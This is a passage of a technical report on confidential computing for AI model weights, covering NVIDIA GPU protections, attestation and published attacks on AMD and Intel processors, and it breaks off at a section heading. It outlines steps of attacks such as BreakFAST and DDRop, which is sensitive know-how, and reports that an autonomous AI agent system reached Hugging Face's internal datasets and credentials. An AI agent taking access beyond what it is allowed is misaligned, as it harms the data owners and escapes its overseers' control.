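Confidential computing gives a GPU a protected region in its own memory and encrypts the traffic between that region and a confidential virtual machine. The traffic still passes through the operator's server, but the operator should not be able to read it. NVIDIA first offered this on the H100, where the virtual machine and the GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer. A newer method lets an approved GPU access the virtual machine's memory directly. NVIDIA planned it for its Blackwell GPUs, but Blackwell servers tested in mid-2026 still used the shared buffer.

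### Why a confidential virtual machine shuts devices out

A confidential virtual machine cannot rely on the IOMMU alone, because the operator controls the IOMMU's tables. The processor therefore encrypts the machine's private memory with a temporary key that the operator never has, and stops the hypervisor from changing that memory. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

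The processor also limits which parts of a virtual machine's memory devices can reach. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a device can reach only the pages that the virtual machine marks as shared, and only if the IOMMU also allows it.

To send data to a network card or drive, the virtual machine encrypts it in private memory and copies the encrypted version to a shared page, where the device collects it. This works well because these devices only have to deliver the data. A GPU has to calculate with the data, so it needs a decrypted copy and a safe place to keep it.

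### How the H100 exchanges encrypted data

NVIDIA publishes few details of the H100's confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the GPU. (The paper first appeared as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.) The operator assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine, which can then send it model weights:

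1. The GPU starts and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret through SPDM. They derive separate keys from it for different parts of the GPU and for each direction of travel.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report and then lets programs use the GPU.
4. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer, with a tag that reveals any change.
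5. The GPU reads the buffer by DMA, checks the tag, and decrypts the weights into its protected region.

Results return the same way in reverse. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so the GPU rejects a message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

The GPU also blocks the host from reading the protected region through the address windows described earlier. Gu and colleagues tested the window that holds the H100's control registers with about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. The researchers want NVIDIA to explain what the remaining locations do and why they have to stay accessible. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also keeps the BMC from accessing customer data and gives it only basic information about the card's health.

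Once a GPU program has used the protected region, the GPU also blocks it from reaching any memory outside that region. This might block GPUBreach's route to the host, but the paper did not test confidential mode.

### What is encrypted, and what is not

| Place | Protection |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine's private memory | The processor encrypts it |
| Shared buffer and PCIe link | NVIDIA's software and the GPU encrypt the data, but some control information stays readable |
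| GPU memory | A firewall blocks outside access; the data is not encrypted |
| NVLink between GPUs | No encryption on Hopper, the H100's generation; encryption on Blackwell |
| Drives and the ordinary network | The virtual machine has to encrypt the data itself |

The weights therefore sit unencrypted in GPU memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted, but the study measured speed and did not check security. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) cites Gu and colleagues' analysis and says that a firewall, rather than encryption, protects GPU memory. The difference matters if an attacker can probe the memory chips. NVIDIA does not claim to stop such sophisticated physical attacks, but probing the H100's memory is difficult because it is inside the same package as the processor.

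Gu and colleagues found readable control information in the shared buffers. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's management processor, but not their sequence numbers or positions in the queue. An operator can see when the driver sends commands, and may be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them. The time a transfer takes can also hint at its size. The researchers reported these weaknesses to NVIDIA and did not show a way to use them to recover weights or prompts.

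Researchers could not fully inspect the route that matters most for weights, because NVIDIA keeps that part of its CUDA software closed. Asad and Grunseid provide some evidence that the route works as described. As 8.25 gibibytes moved from a B200 to the virtual machine, they recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 gibibytes, so the software seems to have encrypted all of the data.

### Direct access with IDE and TDISP

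The shared buffer requires extra copying, and the processor has to encrypt everything in software. Each part of NVIDIA's software also has to protect its own messages, which makes it easier to leave one unprotected by mistake.

Two additions to PCIe avoid this. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts packets on the link in hardware and detects changes to them. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins a confidential virtual machine. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes TDISP as an optional extension, so a PCIe device may not support it.

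*Intel TDX Trusted I/O (TDISP)* outlines how this works on an Intel processor:

1. The device proves its identity and reports its firmware through SPDM.
2. The TDX module, a protected piece of Intel software that the hypervisor cannot alter, helps set up the IDE keys. The hypervisor never sees them.
3. The hypervisor assigns the device to the virtual machine.
4. The virtual machine checks the device against its own rules and accepts the proposed memory mappings.
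5. The device enters a "run" state and can then read and write private memory directly.

The processor and device both have to support the two standards. Any PCIe switch between them has to pass the encrypted packets through.

Direct access also requires the virtual machine to trust the device more. With TDISP, a GPU with compromised firmware can read or change any private page that the virtual machine has mapped for it, whereas a shared buffer limits it to shared pages, which hold mostly encrypted data. The virtual machine therefore has to limit those mappings, much as an ordinary operating system does with an IOMMU.

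### How Intel, AMD and Arm enforce it

All three companies still use the IOMMU, but they take control of private memory away from the hypervisor.

**Intel TDX Connect** implements the processor's side of TDISP, according to Intel (2023). The TDX module manages the translations that lead to private memory, and the IOMMU enforces them. Trusted requests carry a mark called the T-bit inside an IDE-protected packet. Unlike the ATS mark, the T-bit is hard to fake, because a device without the link's keys can't produce a valid packet.

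AMD SEV-TIO adds a protected table to the IOMMU that records each device's security status. Gu and colleagues explain that a device can access private memory only after the virtual machine accepts it as trusted.

Arm's equivalent is the device assignment part of its Realm Management Extension (RME-DA). Arm calls a confidential virtual machine a "realm". The Realm Management Monitor, a small piece of trusted software, controls which devices can join a realm, and the SMMU enforces those restrictions.

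### What NVIDIA, Linux and cloud providers support

The shared buffer is the established method on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's 2025 white paper presents TDISP as a future option for the B100 and B200. Gu and colleagues cite the notes for driver version 590, which list only shared buffers for both generations. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet shipping for their B200 server, which ran driver 595.71.05. A buyer who needs direct access should ask for a working combination of processor, GPU, switch, firmware and driver, because a GPU that supports TDISP is not enough on its own.

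Linux is at a similar stage. Version 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and more work is planned for later versions. Using the shared buffer requires less kernel support. According to NVIDIA's notes, driver 580 required a special version of Linux 6.12 on Intel hosts with Blackwell GPUs, but by 2026 the company was testing on Ubuntu's 6.17 kernel.

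Rubin, NVIDIA's newest GPU generation, is its third with confidential computing. NVIDIA says that a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as one unit. The company offers three ways to use the technology. Confidential virtual machines and confidential containers keep out the host's operator, while Confidential Bare Metal gives a model's owner control of a whole dedicated server.

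NVIDIA launched the bare-metal option on October 21, 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The company also extended support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin servers with x86 processors. The report names several cloud providers:

- Google Cloud is extending support to its A4X Max machines, which use GB300 NVL72 racks. It already documented confidential virtual machines with H100s on its A3 machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).
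- Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential computing, though the report does not list their GPU models or regions.

A company that runs the same model in several places needs this protection in all of them. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre.

### Links between GPUs

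Encrypting PCIe does not protect the data GPUs send each other over NVLink. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, NVIDIA addresses this with a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches to one virtual machine. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, but the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. No other customer shares the links, so the remaining risk is that someone physically taps them.

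Blackwell encrypts NVLink, so several customers can share one server. Yin and Wang divided a B300 server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. They ran two confidential virtual machines at the same time, with two GPUs each, and each machine could see only its own GPUs. Data moved between the two GPUs in one of these machines at 510 gigabytes a second.

The operator still runs Fabric Manager, the software that sets up these groups. A customer can verify the GPUs but not Fabric Manager or the routes it programs into the switches. Encryption should stop the operator from reading misrouted traffic, but the customer has no signed proof that the groups are correctly separated.

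Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely. This prevents a malicious network card from reading GPU memory directly, but it also sends all traffic between servers through both servers' processors and encrypted buffers. They did not measure the slowdown, which could be large for models that run across many servers. Direct transfers could return if both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP.

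### What it costs to run a language model

The table shows how much confidential mode reduced throughput in tests that compared the same hardware with the mode on and off. All the tests used Intel TDX. "Requests" means the number of requests the server handled at once, and a token is a short piece of text.

| Test | GPUs | Model and workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B; 4 to 256 requests; 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
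| NVIDIA | B300 | The same, with 8,192 tokens in | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7; 32 requests; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | The same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B; 16 to 64 requests; standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B; 1 to 32 requests; modified software | Under 1% |
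| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B; 128 requests; default settings | 21% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | The same, with one scheduling setting changed | 9% |
| Yin and Wang | One H200 | Qwen3.6-27B; default settings | 11% |

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is close to the best results but not the worst. All three groups work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, and most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. The large differences are still believable because both independent groups found that the GPU calculates at almost full speed and loses performance when it communicates with the virtual machine or with other GPUs.

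Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. To generate the next token for each request, a server running Qwen3.5-9B sent about 185 commands, which should add 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured an added 2.28 milliseconds, on top of the normal 4.51. Software can reduce this delay by recording a long series of steps that the GPU then runs from one command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

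Copying tokens out of the GPU causes another delay. Serving software normally copies each new token while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. This explains most of the 34–39% loss, and moving the wait to a separate thread nearly eliminated it.

When a model runs across several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that software can't remove, though splitting the model over fewer GPUs reduces it. The overhead is greater when answers are short. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs had a 14.4% performance loss with 256-token answers. Training on eight B200s took 11% to 13% longer with 16-bit numbers and 24% longer in a test with 8-bit numbers.

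Confidential computing makes loading a model onto a GPU much slower. Yin and Wang measured 11 gigabytes a second from the virtual machine to a B300, down from 55 without it, so 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 12 seconds to load instead of 2.5. Loading can be even slower with ordinary software, which took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 8.4 seconds for their modified loader.

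### What attestation tells a model's owner

In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, a service called a key broker holds the decryption key for the model weights and releases it only after checking the attestation evidence.

The processor supplies a signed report on the virtual machine and the software it loaded at launch. The GPU supplies another. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each GPU, and the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its report. Gu and colleagues describe the checks that follow:

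1. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads back to NVIDIA, and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any have been revoked.
2. It checks the signature on the report.
3. It compares the report's measurements, stored in 64 records, with approved values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.

If everything matches, the owner knows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, and that the virtual machine started with the expected software. But an approved program with a flaw could still leak the weights, and anyone who takes over the virtual machine gains full control of its GPU.

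NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the approved measurements and runs the service that checks for revoked certificates, so the owner depends on one company for all the evidence about the GPU. A valid attestation report from the GPU gives the owner little assurance if the operator can defeat the CPU's protection, as *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes for AMD SEV-SNP.

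Attestation usually happens once, when the virtual machine starts, so it adds no delay to individual requests but does not show what happens afterwards. An owner who wants newer evidence has to request another report, and can withhold the keys for the next model or session if that report fails verification.

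## How has confidential computing been broken?

Most published attacks on confidential computing break the processor's part of the protection, not the GPU's. The confidential virtual machine holds the model's weights before sending them to the GPU, and it also holds the keys that encrypt the traffic between the two. An operator who can read that machine's memory can therefore expose the model without attacking the GPU.

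In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks that change how data moves inside AMD's server processors. Two of them, BreakFAST and Mior, involve devices directly. Other researchers have tampered with the wiring between the processor and its memory, an attack that AMD does not try to stop.

### What AMD's security processor guards

AMD's confidential computing, SEV-SNP, depends on the Platform Security Processor, a small Arm processor on the same chip as the main cores. It starts before the main cores and sets up a table that records the owner of each 4 KiB page of memory. The main cores and the IOMMU both check this table, and the IOMMU blocks devices from every page that doesn't belong to the hypervisor.

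For each confidential virtual machine, the security processor also keeps a protected page containing a measurement of the software the machine started with and a policy setting for whether the owner permits debugging. The measurement later appears in the machine's attestation reports, so an attacker who changes it can pass off a malicious machine as an approved one. An attacker who changes the policy to permit debugging can read all of the machine's memory, because the hypervisor can then have the security processor decrypt it.

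AMD builds its processors from several pieces of silicon and joins them with a network called the Infinity Fabric. On an ordinary server, the start-up firmware and the hypervisor configure this network, and the rest of the system relies on them to do it correctly. SEV-SNP is designed to be secure even if both are hostile, but *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that the firmware and hypervisor can still change parts of the configuration. The security processor also relies on its writes reaching memory.

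### BreakFAST switches off the IOMMU's check

Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the security processor into turning off the IOMMU's protection of confidential memory. The chip ranks the sources of requests from level 0, the most privileged, to level 7. The security processor has level 0. The hypervisor and all PCIe devices have level 7, so the chip rejects any attempt by the hypervisor to change this IOMMU setting itself. The attack gets round that in four steps:

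1. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine of its own and permits debugging on it. It may now ask the security processor to write data into that machine's memory.
2. The hypervisor moves the address range of a small component on the chip so that it overlaps this memory.
3. The security processor checks the address, concludes that it belongs to ordinary memory, and writes the data. The chip's routing gives the component priority, so the data goes there instead.
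4. The component opens a window onto the network that controls the whole chip. Through that window, another misdirected write switches off the IOMMU's check of the ownership table.

Any device that can use DMA can then read and write the memory of confidential virtual machines. The operator already controls the server's devices and could do this with an ordinary one, without altering its firmware.

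Switching off the check doesn't remove the encryption, so a device that copies pages may get only scrambled data. But the researchers also used their access to turn on debugging for a victim's virtual machine, after which the security processor would decrypt the machine's pages on request. They also forged attestation reports.

The attacker must control the hypervisor but does not need physical access or to know what the victim is running. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and worked every time on the two AMD processors tested, an EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135 (Zen 5).

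According to the project's web page, XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the researchers told AMD about the flaw on September 26, 2025, and kept it secret until May 12, 2026. AMD (2026) describes two related flaws, both missing locks on configuration registers. It rates the more serious one, CVE-2025-61972, at 8.5 out of 10 and warns that it might let an attacker run code on the security processor.

### Mior uses a graphics card as false memory

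XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the security processor while it is setting up the ownership table. The attacker changes the routing so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device instead of main memory.

The researchers used a graphics card. They believe the security processor checks its writes by reading them back, and the card could return the right values. Start-up therefore finished without an error. Part of the real ownership table in main memory remained unset, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the table's protections.

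The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two tests on an EPYC 9135 processor. In the first, researchers turned on debugging for a confidential virtual machine configured to forbid it, then read and changed its memory. This attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests also succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a virtual machine's memory.

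The attacker has to control the hypervisor, the start-up firmware (UEFI) and a PCIe device. The researchers altered the firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked. That would be difficult for an outside hacker, but the server's owner can install any firmware. The researchers justify assuming that the attacker controls the firmware by citing AMD's own rules: "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI, thus an attacker can modify the UEFI."

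An AI server already contains GPUs with plenty of memory, so its operator might not have to add any hardware to carry out Mior. The GPU only stores and returns data and never has to pass as a trusted device, so checking the identity of the GPUs that join a confidential virtual machine wouldn't prevent the attack.

### Fabricked and Staleus

The Fabricked attack came before Mior, which resembles it. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used altered boot firmware to misroute the security processor's writes during start-up. They found that the routing rules for devices take priority over the rules for main memory. The firmware can't change the memory rules, which the security processor sets and locks, but it could change the device rules to redirect the same writes. Part of the ownership table then kept its initial zeros, and the hypervisor gained access to confidential memory.

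The group first had to confirm that a server would accept altered firmware. They replaced one module of a motherboard's firmware with their own code, and SEV-SNP still started normally.

In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that makes the security processor ignore the processor cores' caches. The cores keep recent data in these caches, so main memory may hold an older version. The security processor normally receives the newest version. With this setting, the hypervisor can give it old data, or let a core's cached copy overwrite something the security processor has just written.

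They used this to forge the protected page that holds the measurement and the debugging policy. They also read and changed the victim's memory, inserted code into the machine, and biased the Linux kernel's random number generator, which could weaken encryption keys that the victim creates later. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) says the attack always succeeds and needs only control of the hypervisor.

### AMD's fixes

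AMD accepted these flaws as its responsibility, because its threat model counts the hypervisor and start-up firmware as possible attackers.

| Attack | Access needed | Processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Some Zen 5 products, according to AMD | Firmware for server makers between November 26 and December 15, 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Shown on EPYC 9334 and 9135 | Firmware for server makers between November 26 and December 15, 2025 |
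| Staleus | Hypervisor | Shown on EPYC 9124 and 9135 | Advisory for CVE-2025-54509 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a PCIe device | Shown on EPYC 9135; Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected | SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December 2026 |

The firmware dates are for the main EPYC server series and show when AMD supplied each fix to server makers. The server makers then have to release their own updates, which a cloud provider may install even later.

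AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the severity of the Fabricked attack at 5.9 out of 10. The score includes harm to a virtual machine's integrity but not to its confidentiality, although Schlüter, Wech and Shinde report that they could both read and change the victim's memory. A customer who ranks updates by score alone would therefore give this one too low a priority.

For Fabricked, AMD also lists the minimum firmware security version that an attestation report should show. The owner of a model can refuse to release the model's key to a server below that version. AMD removed the corresponding values from its BreakFAST bulletin on September 24, 2026, so an owner may have to ask the provider whether the server has that fix.

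Locking individual settings stops the known attacks but doesn't change the design. Giersfeld and colleagues trace BreakFAST to three causes, including the security processor's use of its full privileges for routine requests that don't need them. Mior works on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix. The Infinity Fabric's configuration covers dozens of components, too many to test every combination, so more attacks of this kind are likely.

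All four attacks were on AMD processors, but this is little evidence that Intel's are safer. Fabricked first considered studying Intel but dropped the idea because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. Staleus doesn't apply to Intel TDX or Arm's equivalent, which have no comparable security processor as their root of trust. It is not known whether an attack like BreakFAST would work on either.

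Other attacks exploit the processor's cores instead of its routing:

- **Skyfall** leaks secrets through the timing of instructions. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of its saved state in the processor's cache. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk encryption key this way, although they had changed the test machine's kernel to pause at the right moment. AMD's microcode fix carries the same August date as its first fix for Mior.
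- **StackWarp** lets a malicious host change the pointer that a virtual machine uses to keep track of its running functions. The host can then run its own code inside the machine. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page says it affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in IDE, the standard for encrypting PCIe links. The flaws are in the standard itself, so they could affect products from any company that followed it.

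| Flaw | Weakness | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 | The receiver lacks a check on the order of some packets | It processes packets in the wrong order and uses stale data |
| CVE-2025-9613 | The receiver doesn't fully clear a request that has timed out | It accepts a reply that belongs to a different request |
| CVE-2025-9614 | The receiver doesn't fully clear old packets when a protected connection changes | It accepts delayed packets from before the change |

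The danger in all three is that the receiver accepts a genuine packet at the wrong time. None of them reveals the encryption key. Suppose a GPU requests a block of data and tags the request so that it can recognize the reply. The request times out, and the GPU reuses the tag for a different block. If an attacker has held back the first reply and now releases it, the GPU may treat the old data as the answer to its new request. It would then calculate with the wrong data even though the packet decrypted correctly.

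PCI-SIG said the flaws could leak information, give an attacker extra privileges or cause a crash, depending on the product. It rated them low severity because an attacker needs physical or similarly low-level access to the PCIe link. Intel and AMD published advisories covering some of their Xeon 6 and EPYC 9005 processors, and PCI-SIG issued a correction to the standard for chip makers to follow.

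The low rating makes sense for an ordinary company server, but it is less reassuring for a customer who wants IDE because someone else controls the link. The flaws currently have little effect on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell servers that use the shared buffer. They will matter more as GPUs begin to use TDISP.

### Intercepting the memory bus

Confidential virtual machines keep their data in ordinary memory modules, which anyone who opens the server can unplug. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, but researchers have exploited two weaknesses in this encryption.

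On AMD's processors, the same data written to the same address produces the same encrypted result each time, and Intel's server memory encryption has a similar weakness. Someone who records the memory traffic can tell when a value repeats. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published TEE.fail, which used this weakness to recover secret keys from servers with DDR5 memory, including keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

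That result undermines trust in GPU attestation even though the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. An operator with a stolen signing key can forge the processor's report for an unprotected virtual machine and connect that machine to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's own report is true, so both reports pass the model owner's checks. The owner then sends the decryption key for the weights to a machine that the operator can read.

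**No freshness check.** The processor can decrypt data from memory but can't check whether it is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with an interposer, a board placed between the processor and the memory module. The board makes the module treat selected writes as damaged and discard them, then blocks the warning from reaching the processor. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly.

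The parts for each DDRop interposer cost $159 when built in batches of ten. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker must also control the server's hypervisor and firmware, but the rest of the attack runs in software and requires no further visits to the server.

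On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have cleared a new page table belonging to a virtual machine they controlled. The table kept old contents that they had prepared, and these let their machine reach any physical address in memory. They then did two things:

- They turned on debugging for another customer's virtual machine. Their writes used the wrong encryption key, so the victim's settings turned into random data, and each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. After copying the victim's memory, they restored the original settings. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change.
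- They gave a malicious virtual machine of their own the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's software then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

TDX has a stricter integrity mode that prevents the first attack but not the second, because in the second the attacker changes data encrypted under their own key. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD processors, but the researchers demonstrated the forged reports only on TDX.

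DDRop follows Battering RAM, an attack on the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). DDR5 made that method impractical, so DDRop uses a different one.

### Should physical attacks count?

AMD does not plan to fix TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", as it wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It had given the same answer a month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), about an attack that requires access to the motherboard. NVIDIA also treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for its confidential mode.

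To guarantee freshness, a processor has to keep a version record for every block of memory and check it on each read. Early versions of Intel's SGX did this for a small protected area. Extending it to a server with terabytes of memory would take up space and slow every program, so current designs leave it out, and a firmware update can't add it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. They list several people who could install an interposer without breaking into the building: a technician with access to the racks, someone who handles the server during delivery, or staff acting under a legal order.

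The vendors' threat model fits a customer who is worried about a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor from outside, or an administrator who works remotely and can't enter the data centre. It doesn't fit one who is worried about a company or government that owns the building and wants the data. Such an operator can easily afford the $159 and controls the guards, cameras and locked racks that might prevent the attack.

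AI companies often face this second problem when they place valuable weights in someone else's data centre. Attestation can't solve it, because an attestation report describes the chip and its software but not who has opened the server. A company worried about the operator needs some control over the site, such as the right to inspect servers or post its own guards.

### Connections that reach the wrong machine

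An attacker can also misuse a genuine attestation report. A client usually checks a server's report while opening an encrypted connection. The report proves what software a machine runs, but not that the client is connected to that machine.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a gap in remote attestation. An attacker can forward a legitimate server's attestation report while diverting the client's connection to a compromised server. The client receives a valid report and encrypts its data for the attacker. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to its connection, and none prevented the attack.

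The flaw affects services including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. An attacker can exploit it without breaking a processor or a GPU, so a chip maker's update won't fix it. A standards group is working on a replacement protocol and is adding formal verification, which checks the protocol's design mathematically.

### What researchers have shown on GPUs

The table separates what researchers did with a GPU from what would follow for a model running on one. The last column is inferred from how the systems work, except for TEE.fail, where researchers applied the keys they stole to NVIDIA's confidential computing.

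| Attack | Role of a GPU in the research | Consequence for a model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| BreakFAST, Fabricked, Staleus | None | The operator could take the weights from the virtual machine's memory, or take over its connection to the GPU |
| Mior | A graphics card stood in for main memory | The same |
| PCIe IDE flaws | None; the flaws are in the standard | A GPU that uses direct access might calculate with stale data |
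| TEE.fail | The researchers used keys stolen from processors to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing | The owner could release the weights to an unprotected machine |
| DDRop | None | The operator could read the virtual machine's memory or forge its report |

None of these attacks reads the GPU's protected memory directly. The same kind of interposer wouldn't work on an H100, because the H100's memory is not in separate modules.

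The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found in NVIDIA's own confidential mode are less serious because they expose control information rather than weights or prompts. It is still unknown whether GPUBreach works in that mode.

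## Have such attacks reached AI systems, and what do security standards require?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone stole or altered an AI model's weights through DMA, a peripheral or device firmware, though a closer search might find one. The known breaches of AI companies involved more ordinary methods, such as the misuse of credentials. Proposed security standards for AI developers have become much more detailed since 2024, but the most detailed one does not mention the IOMMU.

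### Confirmed incidents and laboratory results

The closest confirmed case involves Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group.

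Later that month, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, and ran their own workload there. Neither news report describes a hardware attack.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed a different intrusion in July 2026. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

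Attackers have used device firmware against other targets. They have exploited the login flaw in AMI's management controllers, and the Equation group reprogrammed the firmware of hard drives. These cases show that such attacks happen outside laboratories, but not that anyone has used them to steal model weights.

The strongest evidence about weights is still a laboratory result: the GPUBreach researchers copied those of small language models on their own workstation.

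### China's accusation against NVIDIA

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip the company designed for the Chinese market, Fortune (2025) reports. A back door is a hidden way to access or control a system. According to CPO Magazine, the regulator cited unnamed US security experts for its claim that someone could disable the chips remotely and track their location.

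NVIDIA wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It also opposed proposals by some policymakers to require such controls.

The regulator's accusation remains unproven. It relies on unnamed experts, and the denial comes from NVIDIA, which writes and signs the chips' firmware. Attestation could not settle the dispute, because a valid report only shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved. Even if the regulator were right about remote shutdown and tracking, this would not show that anyone could copy weights from the chips.

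### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, is the best-known study of how to protect model weights. Many of the national security experts interviewed for it said that most of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Advanced intruders also usually go undetected for years. Counting only publicly known attacks would therefore understate the danger.

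Attacks through devices should be especially hard to count, because they leave so few traces on the host.

Even a simpler breach can take weeks to understand. 商傳媒's *警惕AI資安風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports that Fireworks' first notice in October did not mention any unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. The company revised the notice about a month later.

A made-up example shows how little silence proves. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that someone has stolen weights through hardware, and that one such theft in ten would become public. Hearing of no theft should lower your estimate only to about 18%:

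0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18

This does not mean that secret thefts are likely. Attackers may not have needed hardware, because easier routes were open.

### Easier ways to get the weights

RAND lists 38 ways, in nine categories, to attack a system that holds model weights. They include tricking employees into revealing passwords, bribing staff, finding a less secure copy, breaking into a building and tampering with supplies. Most have worked against real organizations, though not necessarily AI companies.

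A stolen credential has clear advantages over a malicious device. The thief can use it from another country and, if it opens the weight storage, gets a complete set of files, whereas a device that reads host memory yields scattered pages that the attacker has to reassemble. Criminals can also rent the tools for stealing credentials. RAND cites a $400-a-month service that gets past common forms of multifactor authentication.

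The DDRop interposer costs less than a month of that service, but the attack is still not easy because the attacker has to physically get inside the server.

Insiders may not need attack tools, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders pose a significant risk. Extra copies of the weights also give attackers more places to steal them from. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected the companies to start keeping weights only in data centres.

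商傳媒 links the Fireworks breach to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal and resell access to AI models rather than taking the weights. It cites research by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant that put the cost of the stolen computing at up to $100,000 a day.

### When a capable attacker would choose hardware

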